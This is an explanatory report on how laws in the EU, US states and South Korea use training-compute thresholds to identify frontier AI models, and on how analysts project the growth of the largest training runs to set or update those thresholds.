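# Projected training-compute paths as a basis for AI regulatory thresholds

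## What is a baseline compute trajectory, and why would a regulator want one?

A baseline compute trajectory is a year-by-year projection of the amount of computation that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. A regulator might want one because several laws use training computation to identify the most advanced models, and that amount has grown several-fold a year. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the language models behind chatbots) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties. This threshold stays the same until someone amends it, even as developers build larger models. "Baseline trajectory" has no settled legal meaning. The thresholds now in force are fixed numbers, and schemes to tie a threshold to a projected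 path are still proposals.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these steps used to train it. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 processor, with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

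People usually compare totals this large by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 is one order of magnitude above 10^25. The frontier run is the largest training run anyone has completed by a given date. From here on, a baseline means a projected path over time, usually of the frontier run's compute but possibly of capability, used as a reference for setting or moving a threshold.

Nobody reads training compute off a meter. There are two ways of estimating it, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. One starts from the design of the model:

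training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words on which it trains. The formula multiplies by six because each token takes about two operations per parameter to run through the model, and about four more to work backwards and find how each parameter should change. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more careful calculation, which includes the extra computation for long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. In models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, only the active ones count.

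The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is typically between 20 and 60 per cent in language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the cluster would perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 67 days, which fits the two to four months that large runs usually last.

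Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because chip counts and running times reveal less about a developer's techniques than model designs and data sets do. They report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when an estimator has to guess some of the inputs. Since training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, a twofold error would shift a baseline by five or six months. It would not change the baseline's slope, provided the error is the same for early and late models.

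A baseline also has to count the same compute as the law it supports. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model). Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the final deployed model. In 2024 the choice made little difference to the totals. It matters more now because reinforcement learning, a further kind of training in which the model learns from rewards, has grown in importance relative to pre-training, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). If a statute counts every stage of training, a baseline fitted to pre-training totals would be too low.

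### Compute as a first filter

Training compute appeals to regulators mainly because developers can calculate it before they train a model, and they already plan large runs in detail because the chips cost so much. Capability tests require an existing model, and developers can choose which tests to run or deliberately build a model that underperforms on them. This is the core of Heim and Koessler's case for using compute to trigger regulatory attention. Most of their other arguments are practical. Compute correlates with capability, is easy to calculate, and tracks cost. They estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, so a high enough threshold would not cover start-ups or university laboratories.

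Two of the advantages they list look weaker now than in 2024. They argued that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute, with the same methods, gets a worse model. That is true, but methods vary. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer might reach frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold, by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing ones, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of compute to run the model rather than train it.

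They also argued that outsiders can check compute, since the companies that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model. This is possible in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the regimes in all three jurisdictions it compares rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Anyone who builds a baseline has the same problem, because the historical data consist of disclosures and outside estimates.

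The deeper difficulty is that compute is a weak proxy for risk. Training compute correlates with loss (the error in a model's predictions), loss with capability, and capability with risk. The relation between compute and loss is fairly smooth, but capabilities can jump, or appear to jump, as loss falls gradually, and larger models have done worse on some tasks. Risk also depends on much besides capability, including how many people want to misuse a model and how well hospitals, banks or power companies can withstand an attack. Because every correlation in this chain is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, largely agree, and also conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter.

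When compute is used as a filter, a developer that crosses the threshold must notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The test results, far more than the compute figure, then determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a rough measure in the same way, requiring risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union, although the danger does not begin at that number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries, so any usable threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Compute seems a defensible compromise for deciding which developers to examine. A baseline has the same limit, because even a perfect projection of training compute would not predict how dangerous models will be.

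### How a fixed threshold falls behind

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at the compute of the frontier run, which then grows by a constant factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the frontier run uses *g*^*t* times the threshold compute. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a growth factor of 4.6 a year in its median scenario. At that rate, the frontier run uses 4.6 times the threshold compute after one year, 21 times after two, and about 97 times after three, so the gap grows tenfold roughly every eighteen months. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives a more recent figure of 5 times a year for frontier language models, which would make the gap 125 times after three years.

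In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and estimates put perhaps a handful of others above it. They thought that probably no model had reached 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a United States executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold.

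Whether the drift is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. If 10^25 FLOP marked a constant level of danger, having many more models above it would be a reason for more oversight, and a regulator who raised the threshold to keep the caseload down would be letting dangerous models through. Improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same capability from less compute, would even be a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues instead want the threshold to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, which a fixed number cannot do for long. A baseline lets a regulator with either aim work out how quickly a given number will stop serving that aim, though it does not settle which aim is right.

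### What a regulator can do with a baseline

The least demanding use of a projection is to forecast how many models a fixed threshold will cover. The law stays as it is, and the regulator uses the forecast to plan staffing and budgets. This requires more than a compute path for the largest training run, because the count also depends on how many models developers release and how close those models are to the largest in training compute. Epoch AI combines these inputs and, in its median scenario, projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator that can examine twenty models a year could use such a forecast to see when it will need more examiners or a higher threshold.

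A regulator that schedules threshold increases in advance can also use a baseline to set the size of each step. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold reviewed every six months: if training compute grows four- to five-fold a year, the regulator should allow for a doubling over each period. With annual reviews, each step would have to be four- to five-fold, and the threshold would be out of date by that factor by the end of each year. The schedule also helps developers, because training runs take two to six months and a company would not want the rules to change partway through one.

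A relative threshold is set at a distance from the frontier, for instance one order of magnitude below the largest known training run, rather than by a schedule of numbers. A regulator could apply it without a projection by waiting for each new record and dividing by ten. But then a single unusually large run, or one company's decision about whether to disclose it, would change the threshold for everyone. Erben and colleagues suggest the overall trend in frontier compute as a more stable reference point, and a threshold defined that way depends on a baseline trajectory.

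A regulator can also use a baseline to measure a slowdown, by comparing it with what developers actually do. Growth can slow for reasons unrelated to policy. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and that source of growth may run out around 2027, though developers could compensate with more chips. If that third is a share of growth on a logarithmic scale, losing it would cut the growth rate from 4.6 times a year to about 2.8. A regulator needs a path showing what would otherwise have happened to call this a slowdown, or to credit it to a regulation or an agreement.

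The starting date of that path also matters. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This recent growth is a slowdown if the baseline includes 2023, but it is on trend if the baseline starts in 2024.

### A forecast and a reference path

The word "baseline" can mean a forecast or a reference path, and the two are easily confused. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Its quality depends on its accuracy, and a forecaster who learns something new should update it. A reference path is what a rule treats as normal. It may start as a forecast, but once a threshold depends on it, its authority comes from the rule. It then stays in place until someone with the power to revise it does so, even if the forecast proves badly wrong.

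Suppose a rule sets the threshold at one tenth of a reference path that starts at the compute of today's largest training run and grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, but actual growth immediately falls to a factor of 2.8. After two years, the reference path is at 21 times its starting value and the largest actual run is at about 8 times, so the largest run is less than four times the threshold instead of ten times. After a little over four and a half years, the threshold exceeds the largest run and covers no models. A forecaster would have corrected the path long before then, but the rule would keep raising the threshold unless someone changed it.

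Updating the reference path whenever the forecast changes mostly works for counting models or scheduling threshold increases, though it makes the rules less predictable for developers. It would not work for measuring a slowdown. If growth in frontier compute slows, a path refitted each year to the latest data slows too, which closes the gap that would have shown the slowdown. A regulator who wanted to use the path for both purposes would have to keep two versions, one current and one frozen at a stated date.

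The closest Erben and colleagues come to proposing a published baseline is a forecast. They suggest that regulators issue projected ranges for future thresholds, based on observed growth of four to five times a year, so that developers can plan. The ranges would be explicitly non-binding, and the regulator could depart from them after an unexpected breakthrough.

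## Which laws use a compute threshold, and how can it be changed?

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all have laws that use training compute to identify developers with extra duties. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the others use 10^26. Two US federal measures also used 10^26, but the Trump administration has dropped both. The laws differ most in how the threshold can be changed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend it without a new law, and South Korea's government can do so by decree, but California's legislature would have to pass a bill. None of these procedures requires a forecast.

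| Measure | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | The Commission, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reporting, with further duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly recommendations from a state department |
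| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Safety planning and incident reporting by large developers | The number is in the statute |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and risk management | The government, by presidential decree |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | The Department of Commerce, "as needed on a regular basis" |
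| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025, dropped May 2025) | 10^26 operations | A licence to export the weights of closed models | The Department of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety duties for developers | A state agency from 2027, for the compute figure only |

### The European presumption

The compute threshold was a late addition to the AI Act. The original framework regulated AI systems according to their use. When large models such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) from CERRE, a Brussels think tank. CERRE objects that a single number departs from technology neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does, not how it works. The objection has some force, because a compute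 threshold identifies the most capable models only as long as developers improve capability mainly by using more training compute.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The law presumes that any model above the 10^25 threshold has high-impact capabilities. A model below the threshold can still fall under the rules, but the Commission then has to show that it qualifies.

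A company that puts such a model on the EU market must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think that developers typically know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. The company can contest the classification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists benchmark results and scaling laws (the measured relations between compute and performance) as examples of evidence it might submit. The company's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

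Erben and colleagues infer that lawmakers probably chose 10^25 to capture models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. The Council and Parliament reached their final agreement in December 2023. If they are right, lawmakers based the threshold on the models of that time, without projecting later growth.

### A fixed number for a moving definition

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold does not rise with it. This caused little trouble in 2023, when a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier. Grok 4, however, used about fifty times that much compute. If a company now trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it matches the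 most advanced models, although it very likely does not.

Article 51(3) of the Act provides that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary", so that they reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block but do not have to pass. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty, which would mean the Commission may not leave a threshold unchanged if it has become wrong. But the article contains no deadline, no test of when an update is necessary and no method for calculating the new number, so it would be hard to show on what date the Commission had failed in its duty.

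Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the compute figure as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as technology and industry change. It says the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, should consult scientists, industry and civil society. It also says thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The recital does not mention a baseline, though one could help with this work.

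The Act also does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for an update. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that marks a level of capability. More efficient hardware makes large runs cheaper and therefore more common, which is a reason to raise a threshold that picks out the few most advanced models.

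A threshold that tracks the frontier would be much higher than one that tracks a fixed level of capability. A threshold one order of magnitude below Grok 4 would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold instead tracked the capability that 10^25 FLOP could produce in 2023, and the compute needed for that capability halved every year, it would be about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, forty times lower. The phrases "most advanced" and "state of the art" support the higher number, since both refer to a moving frontier. But a Commission worried about a fixed level of danger could justify the lower number by citing algorithmic improvements, which the Act names explicitly.

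The power to designate smaller models makes it less serious if the threshold is too high, which Erben and colleagues give as a reason why the number need not be perfect. The remedy for a threshold that is too low is weaker. A provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but it must produce the evidence and carry the full duties in the meantime. That procedure suits an occasional unusual case, but it would be a poor way to exempt dozens of models that have crossed the threshold only because the frontier has advanced.

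### What the Commission's guidelines settle

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission will apply these rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They keep the 10^25 presumption, which guidelines cannot change because it is in the Act itself.

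They also introduce a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more compute than this and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This figure has a clearer origin than 10^25. Under Recital 98 of the Act, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, count as general, and the Commission converted that description into compute. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, a one-billion-parameter model would reach 10^23 FLOP with about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more tokens than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose.

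The Commission changed this figure after a public consultation. Its reference examples had included several models below 10^23 FLOP, but it excluded them because universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The figure therefore depended on which existing models the Commission thought representative, and the Commission again used no forecast. Since the figure is only in the guidelines, the Commission can change it again without a delegated act.

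The guidelines also determine what counts towards the higher threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer must include the compute it uses to generate synthetic training data, even data it later discards. It can leave out failed experiments, evaluations and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. Compute is growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, so an error of that size amounts to two or three months of growth.

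Changing which compute counts toward a threshold can change which models it covers, even if the number stays the same. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the training run and another 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data. If both count, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the model crosses a 10^25 FLOP threshold. If only the training run counts, it does not.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For systemic-risk models, the corresponding figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Raising the main threshold to 10^26 would presumably raise that figure tenfold.

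### The dispute over updating

On 20 January 2025, before the duties had begun to apply, a French government document asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August that year, according to a report for MLex, a regulatory news service (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold. The two governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Some experts with quite different concerns also favoured a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

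Erben and colleagues made the most detailed case for a particular number in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They recommended 10^26 FLOP in 2025, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The higher number would let the regulator concentrate on as many models as it could evaluate properly. They also recommended two reviews a year to consider how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and any evidence of better algorithms. These are all observations of what has already happened, so the reviews would not have to rely on the projected ranges that they also suggested publishing.

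Outside experts wrote the study, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Its recommendation of 10^26 is also tentative. Erben and colleagues write that there is no immediately clear answer to where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to include a broader range of models. They add that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. I read the proposal as recommending 10^26 for 2025, if the aim is to supervise ten to twenty frontier models. With growth of 4.6 times a year, the equivalent threshold a year later would be 4.6 × 10^26. Adopting 10^26 late, with no schedule for the next change, would bring back the original problem fairly quickly.

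In early 2026, a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report on an internal note. Work on the criteria for systemic risk had moved down the list. On 9 April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to do so and tens of models looked set to pass the threshold in the coming months.

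EU legislators kept the compute threshold when they adopted the AI Omnibus, the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, in summer 2026. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day the amendment entered into force, still has the 10^25 presumption and the same updating clause. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendment delayed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

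Enforcement has begun on that basis. The AI Office gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission also has more technical help than when France first complained. In June it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes classifying models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel could supply the evidence for a new threshold, but the Commission still decides whether to amend the current one.

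### The United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first American threshold in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The order's general definition of these models relied on judgments about what a model could do, but for the reporting requirement it told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the order applied placeholder thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that exceeding the European threshold is sufficient but not necessary for regulation, whereas exceeding the American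 placeholder was both, so companies did not have to report models below it.

The 10^26 threshold was probably above any model that existed when it was set, unlike the European threshold of 10^25, which covered some existing models. The Department of Commerce had wide discretion to replace the figure, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued that month, required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models above 10^26 operations, and tied that control partly to the strongest models with openly published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before companies had to comply.

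California came close to adopting a threshold that would have adjusted automatically. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, developers would have reached that performance with less compute, so the law would have covered smaller training runs without an amendment. This would have been a capability-equivalent threshold, with developers judging equivalence from benchmarks.

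The state assembly removed this clause after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, and replaced it with a second condition that the training compute also cost more than $100 million. The May version would have covered more models over time as algorithms improved, whereas the final version would have covered fewer as compute became cheaper. *Legal Considerations* assumes that the cost condition made no immediate difference because a 10^26 run already cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost at about $70 million, in which case the condition would have exempted some models from the start.

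A state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, and 10^26 would have applied until it did so. Only the legislature could have changed the cost figure. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, is simpler. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a baseline for California has to include those stages. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, considering technological developments and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. The department can only recommend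 changes, which the legislature need not adopt. It could include a projection of training compute in its review, but SB 53 does not require one.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 added a training-cost test of $100 million, but amendments agreed with Governor Hochul replaced this with a revenue test of $500 million, as in California. More models will pass a fixed threshold over time, but this is less of a problem in these states than in Europe, because the heaviest duties fall only on companies with enough revenue, and the number of those companies should grow much more slowly. The EU's presumption has no revenue test, so a small company that crosses 10^25 FLOP faces the same presumption as Google.

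The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set a national threshold of 10^26 operations.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life if the system's cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The government can therefore change it without returning to the National Assembly. This gives the government about as much freedom as the European Commission has, and more than any California agency has under SB 53.

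## How is the growth of the largest training run projected?

Analysts project the compute used in the largest training run by extending its past growth, by multiplying separate trends in spending, hardware and run length, or by asking experts. Most published projections assume it will grow four- to fivefold each year. All three methods rely on much the same historical data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods. The data have also become sparse, and the largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, from July 2025.

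### Extending the past trend

If training compute grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. An analyst can therefore collect estimates for past models and fit

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

If the fitted line has slope b, compute is multiplied by 10^b each year, so a slope of 0.66 means growth of about 4.6 times a year. The analyst extends the line to project future compute. Fitting the line is routine, but the analyst first has to decide which models to include, what start date to use, and how to handle unusual cases.

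Epoch AI tried many of these choices on 333 compute estimates for notable models, meaning models that are highly cited, state of the art, widely used or historically important. The data run to May 2024.

| Models included | Start of period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models | February 2022 | 4.4 | 1.5 to 11.8 |
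| Ten largest at any time | 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo outliers | 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo outliers | 2018 | 3.3 | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The start year matters because growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, but that they needed large dedicated clusters beyond about 10^22 FLOP. A later start date excludes the faster early growth but leaves fewer models to fit. For the period after February 2022, the interval for compute growth is wide, running from 50 per cent a year to more than tenfold a year.

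The choice of models can matter even more. Language models started out small and caught up with the largest AI models around 2020, so the rate of 9.5 mostly measures catching up. Extending that rate from 2024 would have projected catch-up growth that had already ended. The number of models counted as the frontier makes much less difference. When Epoch AI varied it from the top five to the top twenty, the slope since 2010 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44.

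The outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Most of their compute went into simulating games. Because they appeared just before the slowdown and were far larger than other models of the time, including them makes earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. It lowers the estimated recent growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x per year. Over three years, compute would grow 36-fold at the lower rate, compared with 74-fold at the higher one.

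The intervals in the table do not include the uncertainty from any of these choices. Epoch AI calculated them by repeatedly resampling the models within each sample, so they show how much the slope depends on which models are included. The intervals for the ten largest models since 2010 and since 2018 barely touch, although both describe the same frontier. A regulator who published one fit with its interval would therefore understate the uncertainty.

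One way to test a fitted trend is retrodiction, or using it to "predict" years that have already happened. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in 2020. Growth of four to five times a year from there gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google unveiled Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train the two models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fall within these ranges.

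That is a good fit, but the growth rate came from data that included both models. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found a rate of 3.2 for notable models and 6.9 for the frontier. Those rates give between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, a ninefold range. GPT-4 falls well inside that range, so the method was useful, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have been very precise.

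The estimate has been fairly stable since. The September 2025 update of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute for notable models at 4.4 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for frontier language models is 5 times a year, with an interval of 4 to 6.

### Multiplying separate trends

A fitted line does not explain why training compute grows, or what might stop it. The second method splits growth into causes that an analyst can examine separately. In its May 2025 model, Epoch AI uses three:

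training compute = hardware investment × computing speed per dollar × run duration

Investment here means the purchase price of the whole cluster, including servers and networking, and speed means the speed the chips actually achieve. The projection starts at the beginning of 2025, when the largest cluster cost about $3 billion. An Nvidia H100 chip cost $24,000 to $48,000 including its share of the other equipment, so at $36,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 83,000 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent of that for 100 days, the training run uses about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

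The projection multiplies the annual growth rates of three inputs. Investment grows by a factor of about 3 a year and run duration by about 1.13. Price-performance grows by about 1.3, because leading chips become roughly 1.4 times faster each year but also somewhat more expensive. The product of these rounded figures is 4.4, close to the observed growth of 4.6.

The decomposition matches the fitted trend by construction, because Epoch AI calculated the growth in investment from the growth in training compute and the trends in hardware and duration, not from records of what clusters cost. The match is therefore not independent evidence that the trend is right, but the decomposition is useful for showing what would have to happen for the trend to continue.

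Spending data provide separate evidence. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of individual runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They used amortised cost, which charges each run only for the share of the hardware's working life that it uses up. Because this measure already reflects the length of a run, multiplying its growth by the growth in price-performance gives the growth in compute, which is a factor of about 3.1 a year, or 4.0 at the top of the interval. The comparison is rough because the samples and periods differ, but it suggests that 4.6 may be on the high side over the longer period.

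Growth in training compute can also be broken down using the number of chips instead of dollars. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, training time 1.53 times and chip speed 1.41 times. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute grew 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because developers disclose different things about different models, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with data on all three, the combined growth was 4.3 times a year.

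The two decompositions differ most on training time. It grew by about 50 per cent a year in the historical data, but the May 2025 model projects growth of only 13 per cent. Its low case keeps runs at 100 days, since competition pushes companies to release models often, and its high case has them lengthening by 31 per cent a year before levelling off at about nine months. If training time does grow this slowly, developers have to spend more on chips to keep total compute growing at its historical rate, so a projection can continue that trend while assuming a large change in what produces it.

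### Asking experts

Experts can consider information that past data lack, such as clusters under construction or a company's difficulty raising money. Epoch AI polled 13 of its own staff on 24 March 2025. It asked for a median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile for investment in the largest training run in 2028, and for the number of models near the frontier in 2027. The paths it chose for its scenarios roughly pass through the average answers.

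The staff poll is weak evidence for the compute trend. Staff forecast investment, which is one input to compute growth, but not compute growth itself. They also worked at the organisation that had assembled the data and published the trend, so their answers were unlikely to be independent of it. Epoch AI consulted the poll while designing its scenarios, so the agreement between them does not test either one. A regulator who wanted to check the trend would need to ask people outside the modelling team, preferably including some who build or finance data centres, and later score their forecasts.

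### Checking against physical limits

An extrapolated trend can project more compute than the available power or money could support. To check for this, Epoch AI added up the compute of every notable model its scenarios implied for a given year, a total of about five times the largest run in the median scenario. It divided this total by what one state-of-the-art chip can do in a year to get the number of chips, then multiplied that number by the power each chip needs.

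Epoch AI cut the assumed cost of 2030's largest cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion because the first version of its median scenario needed too much power that year. The revised scenario needs around 50 gigawatts for training, about half of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have by then. Epoch AI also cut the cost of the largest cluster in its aggressive scenario from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, but that scenario still needs 700 gigawatts, about the highest figure in a set of forecasts of total AI power demand by the research organisation RAND.

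AI power projections provide a coarse check on the growth of training compute. Those for 2030 range from 45 gigawatts upwards, and anyone using them has to guess how much of the total will go to training. Cutting a cluster by a third also delays the path by only about three months if training compute grows 4.6 times a year.

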